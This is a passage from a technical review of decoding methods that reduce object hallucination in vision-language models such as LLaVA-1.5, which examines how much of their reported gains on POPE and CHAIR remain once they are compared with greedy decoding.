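On POPE, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO's adversarial questions from 75.8% to 79.7%. The gain on the random questions was larger, at 5.4 points, and the gap between the two was wider on the other image collections. On GQA, for example, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on the random questions and by 0.7 on the adversarial ones. As with AGLA, the gains aren't largest on the adversarial questions, where misleading attention should matter most.

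The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 52.8% to 42.6%. Recall rose from 77.3% to 78.9%, so the reduction didn't come from making the captions less complete.

### Averaging over crops

AGLA blacks out pixels but leaves the rest of the image at its original scale, so a small object stays small. *Do You Keep an Eye on What I Ask?* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ensemble Decoding, which instead takes four overlapping crops of 336 by 336 pixels, the input size of LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder. Each crop contains fewer objects and shows them in more detail.

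They motivated this with artificial images made of 4 to 64 photographs in a grid. They tested whether LLaVA-1.5's attention was highest on the cell containing the object in the question. Masking a quarter of the irrelevant area made this happen more often, and lowering the resolution of the objects made it happen less often, especially with many objects. These results support the idea that clutter and small size both make an object harder to find, although they concern attention rather than the accuracy of the answers.

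At each word, the method adds up the attention that falls on each crop's area. It uses the three layers and then the three heads with the highest average attention. If $s_k$ is the total for crop $v_k$, the weights and final logits are

$$f_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad z_{\text{new}}(y) = (1-\alpha)\,z(y \mid v) + \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{4} f_k\,z(y \mid v_k)$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. This is a true weighted average, so it avoids the extra sharpening in AGLA's sum. The constant $\tau$ is 0.01 for short answers, which means that a crop with 0.05 more attention than another gets about 150 times its weight. In practice one crop will often dominate.

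AGLA applies the plausibility constraint to the probabilities from the original image, whereas in Ensemble Decoding, Cho and colleagues apply it to the weighted probabilities from the crops, again with a threshold of 0.5. (Their printed inequality omits the weights on one side, so this description follows their text.) Suppose the full image gives a false "Yes" a probability of 73%, while the crops together give "No" 75%. AGLA's constraint would discard "No" before a second view could have any influence, while Ensemble Decoding's would discard "Yes". The crops can therefore correct a confident mistake, but they can also override a confident answer that was right.

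Averaged over the three image collections, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial questions was 76.0% with sampling, 81.1% with AGLA and 82.8% with Ensemble Decoding. Ensemble Decoding had a higher hit rate than AGLA (86.5% versus 82.1%), and its false-alarm rate was about one point higher. This is consistent with Ensemble Decoding mainly making real objects easier to detect. Cho and colleagues didn't compare these methods with greedy decoding.

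Replacing the attention weights with equal weights for all four crops lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 81.2% on COCO's adversarial questions and from 89.6% to 83.6% on the random questions. A crop that misses the object pushes the answer toward "No", so equal weights should make the model miss more objects that are present. The comparison also complicates the attention-deficiency hypothesis, because LLaVA's own attention, once restricted to suitable layers and heads, was evidently good enough to pick a useful crop much of the time.

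When generating captions, Ensemble Decoding updates its crop weights for each word, whereas AGLA keeps one mask for the whole caption. Both had an invented object in 43.0% of captions, but recall was 82.5% for Ensemble Decoding and 78.9% for AGLA. Ensemble Decoding was also the slowest, taking 16.42 units of time per image, compared with 7.33 for AGLA and 5.25 for sampling. A faster version that uses only the highest-weighted crop took 6.96, but its recall fell to 74.0%, slightly below that of sampling. The other crops apparently help the model mention more of the scene.

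Cropping can cut an object in half or lead the model to count it twice, and Cho and colleagues found that their method struggled with MME's counting questions. Cropping can also remove context that an answer depends on. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared zooming in on a region with highlighting it in the full image. For InternVL2-8B, zooming worked best when the object covered less than 10% of the image, and highlighting worked best when it covered more than 30%. The stronger Qwen3-VL-8B often did better with highlighting even for smaller objects.

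The same paper found that a badly placed view can be worse than none. On simple questions from TallyQA, a counting benchmark, InternVL2-8B scored 53.6% without guidance and 48.2% when the experimenters moved the boxes away from the right objects. On complex questions, the scores were 47.8% and 47.1%. These views enter the model as additional images, so the numbers don't transfer directly to methods that combine logits.

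Active-Look runs two object detectors and zooms in on regions where they disagree. Looking again seems a safer response to disagreement than subtracting one side's scores.

### One helpful and one harmful view

Jiang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion*, use both operations at once. Their method, Positive-and-Negative Decoding, takes cross-attention maps from several layers of BLIP-ITM, the matching model that AGLA also uses. It averages the maps to get $M_{\text{avg}}$ and strengthens the visual features wherever the average is high. For the harmful view, it takes the lowest value across the layers at each position, so that only regions with high relevance in every layer stand out, and mixes the features there with random noise:

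$$V_{+} = V\,(1 + \lambda M_{\text{avg}}), \qquad V_{-} = \begin{cases} \text{noised } V & \text{where } \min_i A_i \ge \tau \\ V & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

$$z_{\text{new}}(y) = z(y \mid V) + \alpha\,z(y \mid V_{+}) - \gamma\,z(y \mid V_{-})$$

$A_i$ is the normalised map from layer $i$. If all three views give the same logits, the formula multiplies them by $1 + \alpha - \gamma$, so it sharpens the distribution only when $\alpha$ is larger than $\gamma$.

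On adversarial POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 78.5% to 84.0%, compared with 83.1% for AGLA. InstructBLIP's rose from 75.7% to 82.2%, compared with 81.1% for AGLA. Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer model, improved much less, from 86.5% to 87.3%.

The paper tested the two views separately and together on LLaVA-1.5. Adding only the helpful view gained 4.6 points, subtracting only the harmful view gained 3.7, and doing both gained 5.5. The paper calls the two views "strongly synergistic", but the combined gain is well below the 8.3-point sum of the separate gains, so most of what one view contributes overlaps with the other.

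The paper describes its baseline as greedy decoding in the text but labels it "regular" in the tables. The baseline probably reflects sampling, because LLaVA-1.5's baseline accuracy of 78.5% is about five points below An and colleagues' greedy result on COCO.

Some of the LLaVA-1.5 results are also inconsistent. For the random questions, the paper reports 98.29% precision and 88.99% recall, which imply an accuracy of about 93.7% on a balanced test, but the reported accuracy is 87.33%. The adversarial scores are much closer to being consistent, and the method's InstructBLIP scores are consistent on all three versions of the test, so those are the better evidence.

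If both views use the same map, a bad map also affects both, so neither view can correct the resulting error in the other. Suppose the question is about a bowl that isn't in the image, and BLIP-ITM highlights a round lamp. The helpful view strengthens the lamp, which could raise the margin for "Yes" from 0.4 to 0.8. The harmful view blurs the lamp, which could lower the margin to −0.5. With both weights at 1, the combined margin is 0.4 + 0.8 − (−0.5) = 1.7, and the probability of a false "Yes" rises from 60% to 85%.

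### Adjusting attention instead of the image

*SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) changes the model's attention while it writes a caption, rather than combining scores from different images. It intervenes at punctuation marks and words such as "and", which tend to attract heavy attention despite having little meaning. Shukla and Kira found that 88.4% of hallucinations came within five tokens of such a word or mark. That number is hard to interpret without a comparison to correct words, many of which must also fall within that distance because captions contain a comma, full stop or "and" every few words.

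At each of these points, the method collects the nouns and adjectives written since the last one. It then makes two maps. The first shows where the model is attending, and the second uses GradCAM to trace the scores of those words back to the image. Unlike AGLA's map, this one explains the vision-language model's own output. The method measures their overlap as the area the maps share divided by the area they cover together:

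$$o = \frac{|R_{\text{attention}} \cap R_{\text{GradCAM}}|}{|R_{\text{attention}} \cup R_{\text{GradCAM}}|}, \qquad A \leftarrow \begin{cases} \alpha_1 A & \text{if } o > 0.5 \\ \alpha_2 A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method uses $\alpha_1 > 1$ to concentrate attention on the same regions and $\alpha_2 < 1$ to spread it more widely. The paper's appendix swaps the two labels. Under the main text's definitions, the factors for LLaVA-1.5 are $\alpha_1 = 1.8$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.6$.

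This rule has the same weakness as Mixture of Decoding's. If the model calls a lamp a bowl, GradCAM should highlight the lamp, because the lamp made "bowl" likely. The model may well be attending to the lamp too, in which case the maps agree and the method reinforces the mistake. The method also acts after the word is in the caption, so it can only influence later words.

The reported results are very good. With LLaVA-1.5, 21.3% of captions contained an invented object, compared with 25.7% for the best competing method and 36.9% for HALC. But the table leaves out AGLA and ordinary greedy decoding or sampling, so it doesn't show how much the method improves on the unmodified model. On AMBER, the method's captions mentioned 57.2% of the annotated objects, more than any competitor's, which suggests that it doesn't reduce hallucination merely by saying less.

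Removing GradCAM raised the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with an invented object from 21.3% to 47.4%. This gap may overstate the map's benefit because the variant without it used a crude rule, reinforcing attention only if the attended area exceeded half of the image. Focused attention would rarely cover that much, so the variant would spread attention out almost every time. A randomly placed map the same size as GradCAM's would be a fairer control.

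Two of the paper's results also differ without explanation. The 21.3% is an average over limits of 256 and 512 tokens, but a separate test with the same factors and a 512-token limit gave 29.7%. If both tests used the same images, the result at 256 tokens would be about 13%. LLaVA-1.5's captions average around 100 words in Cho and colleagues' tests, so the 256-token limit should rarely have cut them off.

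SAGE adds only about 11% to decoding time because it computes the GradCAM map only at the chosen points. It can't be meaningfully used on POPE, because a one-word answer ends before there is anything to check.

### Comparing the methods

The same model's baseline can differ greatly between papers. On COCO's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5 with sampling had a false-alarm rate of about 35% in the Mixture of Decoding tests and 15% in those by An and colleagues. Scores in the table below can therefore be compared only within a row. They are accuracies on POPE's adversarial questions with LLaVA-1.5, unless otherwise noted in the row.

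| Method | Source of the map | What changes in the second view | Operation | Baseline → method | Compared with greedy decoding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGLA | BLIP-ITM with GradCAM | Least relevant pixels turn black | Add | 76.0 → 81.1 | Yes, in a separate test |
| Object-aligned contrast | DINO attention | Most salient 80% disappears | Subtract | 77.4 → 81.9 | No |
| SECOND | Model's own attention | Fewer and coarser patches | Mainly subtract | 87.7 → 89.7 (LLaVA-NeXT, COCO popular) | Baseline's decoding rule not named in the results |
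| Mixture of Decoding | Model's own attention | Least attended 80% of tokens become zero | Add or subtract | 75.8 → 79.7 (COCO) | No |
| Ensemble Decoding | Model's own attention | Four crops replace the full image | Add, as an average | 76.0 → 82.8 | No |
| Positive-and-Negative Decoding | BLIP-ITM attention | One view strengthens the relevant region, one adds noise to it | Add one, subtract the other | 78.5 → 84.0 | Called greedy, but probably sampling |
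| SAGE | Model's own attention and GradCAM | No second view; attention changes | Neither | 21.3% of captions with an invented object; no plain baseline | No |

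## The reported gains, and what remains against greedy decoding

An and colleagues measured AGLA mainly against ordinary sampling, so the gains they report combine any effect of the masked image with the benefit of choosing words less randomly. Comparing AGLA with greedy decoding can separate the two. An and colleagues ran one such comparison, and other papers report greedy results for the same model and questions.

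### AGLA against ordinary sampling

An and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Qwen-VL with 7 billion and MiniCPM-V with 2.4 billion. They used $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$ on POPE, ROPE, CHAIR and LLaVA-Bench. The results are averages over three runs, reported without standard deviations. In the tables, "Regular" means ordinary sampling.

Besides VCD, the comparison includes DoLa, which contrasts the scores from later and earlier layers of the language model, and OPERA, which penalises words likely to lead to hallucination. OPERA uses beam search, which compares several continuations instead of sampling one, so its scores already benefit from less randomness. The table gives POPE accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter models, averaged over the three image collections.

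| Model and POPE version | Regular | VCD | OPERA | AGLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 83.49 | 86.84 | 87.53 | 88.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5, popular | 79.98 | 82.65 | 84.21 | 85.14 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 76.03 | 77.31 | 80.88 | 81.13 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 80.42 | 84.11 | 85.07 | 87.30 |
| InstructBLIP, popular | 76.09 | 79.94 | 78.33 | 81.86 |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 72.37 | 76.32 | 75.50 | 77.29 |

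AGLA's average gain over sampling is 5.5 points. Its lead over OPERA on LLaVA-1.5 is much smaller, at about one point on the random and popular versions and 0.25 points on the adversarial version. The average gain over sampling is 5.0 points for the larger LLaVA-1.5 and 5.9 for the larger InstructBLIP, but only 2.1 for Qwen-VL and 2.3 for MiniCPM-V.

The largest gains were on ROPE, where the model names five marked objects from a list of 50 classes. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 18.5% to 60.5% when all five objects were of the same class, from 7.0% to 27.2% on the random mixture, and from 2.8% to 7.7% when all five differed. On the two sets designed to catch repeated answers, its accuracy rose from about 10% to 44%. MiniCPM-V gained far less, for example from 18.3% to 25.4% on objects of the same class.

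Sampling is a particularly weak baseline for this task because there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right class a probability of 40% and spreads the other 60% evenly over the remaining 49 classes. Sampling is right 40% of the time, while greedy decoding is always right. AGLA's plausibility constraint would remove every wrong class regardless of the masked image, so sampling with it would also always be right.

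Some of LLaVA-1.5's sampled answers may also have been invalid. If recall is averaged over classes in proportion to their size, it equals accuracy unless some answers are left out. With sampling, accuracy was only 70% to 73% of recall on all five ROPE sets, whereas with AGLA the two were almost equal. This could mean more than a quarter of the sampled answers didn't name a class on the list. Without a greedy baseline, it's impossible to tell from the ROPE results how much of the gain comes from seeing the objects better.

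The next table gives the results for captions (CHAIR) and open-ended answers (LLaVA-Bench).

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5, Regular | LLaVA-1.5, AGLA | InstructBLIP, Regular | InstructBLIP, AGLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object | 51.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 49.0% |
| Share of mentioned objects that are invented | 15.2% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |
| Recall of annotated objects | 75.2% | 78.9% | 71.1% | 72.5% |
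| GPT-4 score for accuracy, out of 10 | 2.61 | 3.83 | 2.82 | 4.59 |
| GPT-4 score for detail, out of 10 | 3.65 | 4.39 | 3.36 | 4.59 |

For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object fell by eight points, or 40 captions out of 500. Recall also rose, so the captions didn't become more accurate simply by mentioning less. However, recall rose with DoLa, VCD and OPERA too, to between 77.2% and 78.5%, so most of the increase isn't specific to AGLA.

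All ten sentence rates in the paper's comparison are whole numbers, although each caption in a sample of 500 would change a rate by only 0.2 points. The paper may have rounded the rates, or the sample may have been smaller than 500. With 100 images, the standard error of each rate would be about five points, and the eight-point fall would be much less certain.

On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 scored captions two at a time and was told to ignore their order. OPERA scored 3.68 for accuracy on LLaVA-1.5, so a method without sampling achieved most of the improvement over the 2.61 baseline.

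### What each part of AGLA contributes

An and colleagues removed or changed parts of AGLA in tests with LLaVA-1.5 on COCO's popular questions. All the variants used sampling.

| Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full AGLA | 86.12 |
| Patch-level mask | 85.77 |
| No plausibility constraint | 85.66 |
| Soft mask | 85.51 |
| Feature-level mask | 85.27 |
| Same masking ratio for every image | 84.83 |
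| Random mask | 83.56 |
| Masked image alone | 83.53 |
| Regular sampling | 81.88 |

Removing the plausibility constraint lowered the score by only 0.46 points, probably because AGLA's addition of the two outputs already makes sampling less random, so the constraint has little further effect on questions with two possible answers.

The version with a random mask still gained 1.7 points over regular sampling, about 40% of the full method's gain. The guided mask added another 2.6 points. This probably overstates the value of GradCAM's choice of regions, because the random mask blacked out scattered pixels, which damaged every object in the picture, including the one in the question. A fairer control would hide randomly chosen regions of the same size and shape as AGLA's.

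Using a fixed masking ratio lowered the score by 1.3 points, more than any change to the shape of the guided mask did. The paper doesn't specify the ratio, so the loss could be due to either an unsuitable value or the lack of adaptation.

### Why less random sampling raises the score

Yin and colleagues' question about a cell phone that isn't in the image shows how large this effect can be. The model hallucinates a phone 8.8% of the time with sampling and never with greedy decoding.

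If AGLA's masked image produced exactly the same logits as the original, adding them with $\alpha = 2$ would cube the odds of "Yes":

$$\left(\frac{0.088}{0.912}\right)^3 \approx 0.0009$$

The probability of "Yes" would fall to about 0.09%. Over 1,000 questions like this one, the number of invented phones would fall from about 88 to about one, even though the second image provided no new information.

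An and colleagues also tested AGLA with other decoding rules, so we can see how its gain depends on how random the baseline is. Top-k sampling draws from the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least $p$. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO's adversarial questions.

| Decoding rule | Without AGLA | With AGLA | Gain |
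|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 78.50 | 83.80 | 5.30 |
| Ordinary sampling | 78.96 | 83.87 | 4.91 |
| Top-p, p = 0.7 | 80.13 | 84.23 | 4.10 |
| Top-k and temperature 0.5 | 80.60 | 84.33 | 3.73 |
| Top-p and temperature 0.5 | 81.50 | 84.50 | 3.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 81.77 | 84.33 | 2.56 |
| Greedy decoding | 83.63 | 85.00 | 1.37 |

The gain shrinks steadily as the baseline improves, from 5.30 points to 1.37. With AGLA, accuracy varies by only 1.2 points across the seven rules, because AGLA already removes most of the randomness that the other rules are meant to limit.

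The table also suggests that differences of about a point between sampled runs can arise by chance. Adding top-k sampling, which keeps only the 50 most probable tokens, to a temperature of 0.5 lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, although it should hardly matter when only "Yes" and "No" are likely.

AGLA also helped much less on the model that lost less from sampling. In Yin and colleagues' tests on COCO, greedy decoding beat sampling by an average of 3.4 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 1.3 points on Qwen-VL. AGLA's average gains over sampling on the same questions were 4.4 and 1.3 points. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the papers may have used different versions of Qwen-VL.

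### Greedy decoding on POPE

The next table compares AGLA's results with Yin and colleagues' greedy results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The AGLA scores use sampling, as in the main experiments.

| Images and POPE version | Sampling, An and colleagues | AGLA | Greedy, Yin and colleagues | AGLA minus greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 83.29 | 87.46 | 87.1 | +0.4 |
| COCO, popular | 81.88 | 86.12 | 85.8 | +0.3 |
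| COCO, adversarial | 78.96 | 83.87 | 83.6 | +0.3 |
| A-OKVQA, random | 83.45 | 89.28 | 88.6 | +0.7 |
| A-OKVQA, popular | 79.90 | 85.63 | 85.2 | +0.4 |
| A-OKVQA, adversarial | 74.04 | 78.85 | 78.8 | +0.1 |
| GQA, random | 83.73 | 88.89 | 89.4 | −0.5 |
| GQA, popular | 78.17 | 83.67 | 84.0 | −0.3 |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.08 | 80.66 | 80.9 | −0.2 |

On average, AGLA beat sampling by 5.1 points and greedy decoding by 0.1. Its lead over greedy decoding on each of the three COCO versions was about eight to eleven questions out of 3,000, and it did slightly worse than greedy decoding on GQA. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the average lead over greedy decoding was about 0.4 points. In its standard configuration, AGLA is therefore about as accurate as greedy decoding, which runs the model only once per word and needs no matching model.

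The ablations also look different against greedy decoding, which scored 85.8% on COCO's popular questions. Only the full method beat that score. The patch-level mask matched it, and the random mask was 2.2 points lower. A poor second image can evidently reduce accuracy by more than AGLA's reduced randomness improves it.

#### Can the two papers be compared?

Comparing results across papers is risky because small differences in prompts or code can change a model's answers. Both papers ran greedy decoding on COCO's adversarial questions, which provides a check for such differences. An and colleagues obtained an accuracy of 83.63% and Yin and colleagues 83.6%, both with a hit rate of about 76%. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so the close match suggests that the two papers used very similar setups.

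*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also reports greedy accuracy, which was 85.49% over all 9,000 COCO questions. The average was 85.5% for Yin and colleagues and 85.8% for AGLA.

Other papers report quite different greedy baselines. In *Revisit What You See* (2025), LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 89.07%, 85.63% and 79.27% on what appear to be COCO's random, popular and adversarial questions. AGLA would seem to lose 1.6 points on the random questions and gain 4.6 on the adversarial ones compared with those scores. When Liu and colleagues introduced LLaVA-1.5, they reported F1 scores of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2, each higher than AGLA's (85.97, 84.71 and 82.63). Different prompts might explain this, since F1 depends on how readily a model answers "Yes". The comparison with Yin and colleagues is more trustworthy because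 their greedy result matches An and colleagues' own.

#### AGLA's own greedy comparison

The last row of the decoding table gives the cleanest evidence that the masked image helps. An and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without AGLA, and adding AGLA raised accuracy on the adversarial COCO questions from 83.63% to 85.00%, or 41 more correct answers out of 3,000. About 26 of these came from recognising objects that were present and 15 from rejecting objects that were absent.

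Reduced randomness can't explain this gain, and chance probably can't either. A net improvement of 41 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level as long as AGLA changed fewer than about 430 correct or incorrect answers in total. It seems unlikely to have changed more than that. (This calculation treats the questions as independent, although six of them share each image, so the true threshold is somewhat lower.)

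The comparison also covers only one model and one version of POPE. It uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ instead of the usual 2 and 0.5, and the paper doesn't explain the change. If An and colleagues chose these values after seeing results on the same questions, the 1.4-point gain is probably somewhat overstated.

#### What the tests of α and β add

An and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on the same adversarial questions, this time with sampling. One result appears in both sets of tests, which implies that they held $\beta$ at 0.1 while varying $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ at 3 while varying $\beta$.

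| α (β = 0.1) | Accuracy | β (α = 3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.80 | 1 | 83.53 |
| 1 | 82.83 | 0.5 | 84.00 |
| 1.5 | 83.40 | 0.2 | 83.90 |
| 2 | 83.80 | 0.1 | 84.11 |
| 3 | 84.11 | 0.01 | 84.73 |

Because a larger $\alpha$ also makes sampling less random, the left half of the table doesn't isolate the effect of the masked image. AGLA's sampling is still random enough to lower its accuracy. With $\alpha = 1$, sampled AGLA scored 82.83%, below plain greedy decoding, while greedy AGLA with apparently the same settings scored 85.00%. This is a good reason to combine AGLA with greedy decoding for questions with short answers.

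The right half is more informative. Accuracy was lowest at $\beta = 1$, where AGLA is equivalent to plain greedy decoding, and 1.2 points (36 questions) higher at $\beta = 0.01$. Almost all of this increase came from a higher hit rate. If AGLA only reduced randomness, accuracy should have been highest at $\beta = 1$.

The three values in between differ by only 0.2 points, so the shape of the trend is unclear. But the 1.2-point gain is close to the 1.4 points from the greedy comparison. Together they suggest that the masked image contributes a little over one point on these questions, roughly a quarter of the 4.9-point gain over sampling. This contribution includes the effect of any information about the object that comes from the matching model.

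Running AGLA with a second copy of the original image in place of the masked one would help confirm this estimate, because it would keep all the sharpening but remove the information the masked image adds. An and colleagues don't report this control. Its result would probably fall between the 81.8% they obtained at a temperature of 0.5 and the 83.6% of greedy decoding, compared with 83.9% for AGLA. If so, the masked image adds between about 0.2 and 2.1 points in the standard configuration.

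### Greedy decoding on captions

There is no comparison of AGLA with greedy decoding on captions, and results from other papers conflict. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that 49.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's greedy captions contained an invented object, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points over five seeds. Bendre and colleagues found 50.0%. AGLA's 43.0% is clearly lower than both, which suggests that more of its gain might remain on captions than on POPE.

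But on InstructBLIP, the same comparison favors greedy decoding. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* reports a greedy rate of 45.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with AGLA's 49.0%.

The baselines also differ. With sampling, LLaVA-1.5's rate was 57.4% in Bendre and colleagues' tests and 51.0% in An and colleagues'. Greedy decoding lowered the rate by 7.4 points in Bendre and colleagues' tests, and AGLA lowered it by 8.0 points, to 43.0%, in An and colleagues'. If greedy decoding had the same effect in An and colleagues' setup, it would give about 43.6%, nearly the same as AGLA.

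Caption length makes such comparisons even less reliable. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) limits captions to 64 tokens and reports greedy rates of 20% to 25% for three models, with recall between 54% and 59%. Bendre and colleagues allow up to 1,024 tokens. A short limit probably also explains the greedy rate of 21.6% that Yin and colleagues report. In their tests, switching from sampling to greedy decoding lowered the rate by only 1.6 points. Greedy decoding could account for anything from a fifth to nearly all of AGLA's improvement on captions, depending on which of these results applies to AGLA's tests.

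Later work has also reused the sampling baseline. For example, Cho and colleagues took their CHAIR baselines from An and colleagues, so Ensemble Decoding's advantage over ordinary captions is uncertain in the same way.

### Applying the constraint alone

Yin and colleagues tested the role of randomness more directly for methods that subtract the second set of scores, by applying the plausibility constraint to ordinary sampling without a second image. The table shows accuracy on POPE's GQA questions.

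| Model and POPE version | Sampling | Constraint only | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, random | 84.6 | 86.1 | 86.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, popular | 80.6 | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, adversarial | 78.2 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| Qwen-VL, random | 81.5 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
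| Qwen-VL, popular | 76.8 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 76.4 | 77.9 | 78.6 |

The constraint alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, although the paper's text gives the gain as about 2.5%. On average, the constraint's gain was 69% of VCD's. Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the improvement. This is a little too strong, since VCD was ahead of the constraint alone in all nine rows. Part of that lead may come from VCD answering "Yes" more often.

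The constraint, which Yin and colleagues also describe as turning sampling into greedy decoding, does so only for questions on which the model is already confident. On COCO, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the random questions from 83.6% to 85.4%, while greedy decoding reached 87.1%. That closed about half of the gap to greedy decoding, as it did on the other two versions of the questions. The remaining errors come from questions on which both answers are probable enough to pass the constraint.

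This also means that constraint-only sampling is too weak a control for AGLA, and greedy decoding is the better baseline. AGLA's threshold of 0.5 removes more of the less probable answers than VCD's usual 0.1, and adding the outputs for the two images sharpens the distribution over the answers that remain.

In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment, testing four subtractive methods with the constraint on ($\beta = 0.1$) and off ($\beta = 0$). They used LLaVA-1.5-7B with sampling. Besides VCD, they tested instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which adds a misleading instruction to the prompt for the second run. They also tested self-introspective decoding (SID), which keeps only the visual tokens with the least attention, and attentional vision calibration (AvisC), which keeps only those with unusually high attention.

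With all four methods, the constraint reduced hallucination in AMBER captions and raised F1 on POPE. The paper shows these results only in a plot, so their exact size is hard to judge. The captions were already generated with top-p and top-k sampling, which suggests that the constraint helps even when other rules exclude the least probable words. The experiment doesn't show how the methods would compare with greedy decoding.

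### Replacing the contrast with random noise

Bendre and colleagues extended the test to captions and newer models. They had three models describe 500 COCO images, with a threshold of 0.1 wherever the constraint applied. The table shows the share of captions with at least one invented object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
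| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding had the lowest rate on all three models. VCD, which includes the constraint, did worse than the constraint alone each time, so its subtraction step apparently increased hallucination in these tests. SID did better than the constraint alone by 1.6 points on LLaVA-1.5, but that difference is small for 500 captions. The paper doesn't report recall, so greedy captions might have contained fewer invented objects partly because they mentioned fewer objects.

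Greedy decoding also scored highest on LLaVA-Bench. LLaVA-1.5 scored 56.1 with sampling, 56.7 with the constraint and 62.1 with greedy decoding. For Qwen2.5-VL, the scores were 73.9, 80.6 and 83.6. The constraint accounted for most of greedy decoding's gain over sampling on Qwen2.5-VL, but very little of it on LLaVA-1.5. Less randomness plausibly also explains part of AGLA's higher GPT-4 scores.

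Bendre and colleagues measured how closely the constraint approximates greedy decoding by dividing the number of distinct tokens that two answers share by the number that appear in either. For LLaVA-1.5, the overlap with greedy answers was 0.34 without the constraint, 0.41 at $\beta = 0.1$, 0.51 at $\beta = 0.6$ and 0.97 at $\beta = 1$. At AGLA's usual $\beta = 0.5$, the constraint alone would therefore produce answers that still differ considerably from greedy ones.

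In their last control, Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's difference between the original and noised logits with random numbers of about the same mean and spread, and kept the constraint. With this change, 51.4% of LLaVA-1.5 captions contained an invented object, compared with 57.2% for VCD. The same substitution in SID gave 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID itself. These figures are averages over three runs.

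Replacing the differences between the two sets of logits with noise did not meaningfully change SID's results and improved VCD's. If those differences carried useful information about which objects were real, the captions should have become worse. It is not entirely clear whether the noise varied between tokens. If every token received the same random number at a given step, softmax would cancel it, and the test would only apply the constraint. Either way, these captions were at least as good without the second image.

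None of these controls used AGLA. Its second image keeps the regions that best match the prompt, while VCD's has noise added everywhere, so a failure of one method doesn't imply a failure of the other. AGLA's 1.4-point gain with greedy decoding is evidence that its second image contains useful information. A noise control would still be worthwhile for AGLA's captions, because there is no greedy result for them and the mask depends on a general request that names no object.

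## Does the second view tell present objects from absent ones?

With greedy decoding, AGLA answered 41 more of COCO's 3,000 adversarial questions correctly. The masked image may have helped the model distinguish pictures that contain an object from pictures that don't, or it may only have biased the model towards "Yes" or "No". The hit rate and the false-alarm rate can separate these explanations. A real correction lowers the false-alarm rate without lowering the hit rate, or raises the hit rate without raising the false-alarm rate. A bias towards "Yes" raises both rates, and a bias towards "No" lowers both.

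### Separating discrimination from bias

Many methods raise both rates by different amounts, so the direction of change doesn't always settle the matter. Signal detection theory offers a finer measure. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, the theory models an observer who answers "Yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two numbers describe this observer:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

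Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the evidence separates present objects from absent ones. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold, and a positive value means the observer is biased towards answering "No". *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies the same measures to models that judge whether two photographs show the same animal. For an unbiased model, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy and a $d'$ of 2 to 84%.

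With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B is biased towards answering "No" on COCO. In tests by Bendre and colleagues, it answered "Yes" for 3,453 of 4,500 present objects and 257 of 4,500 absent ones. That is a hit rate of 76.7% and a false-alarm rate of 5.7%, which give a $d'$ of 2.31, a $c$ of 0.42 and an accuracy of 85.5%. Moving the threshold to the neutral point with the same $d'$ would raise the hit rate to 87.6% and the false-alarm rate to 12.4%. Accuracy would rise by two points to 87.6%, but the number of hallucinated objects would more than double.

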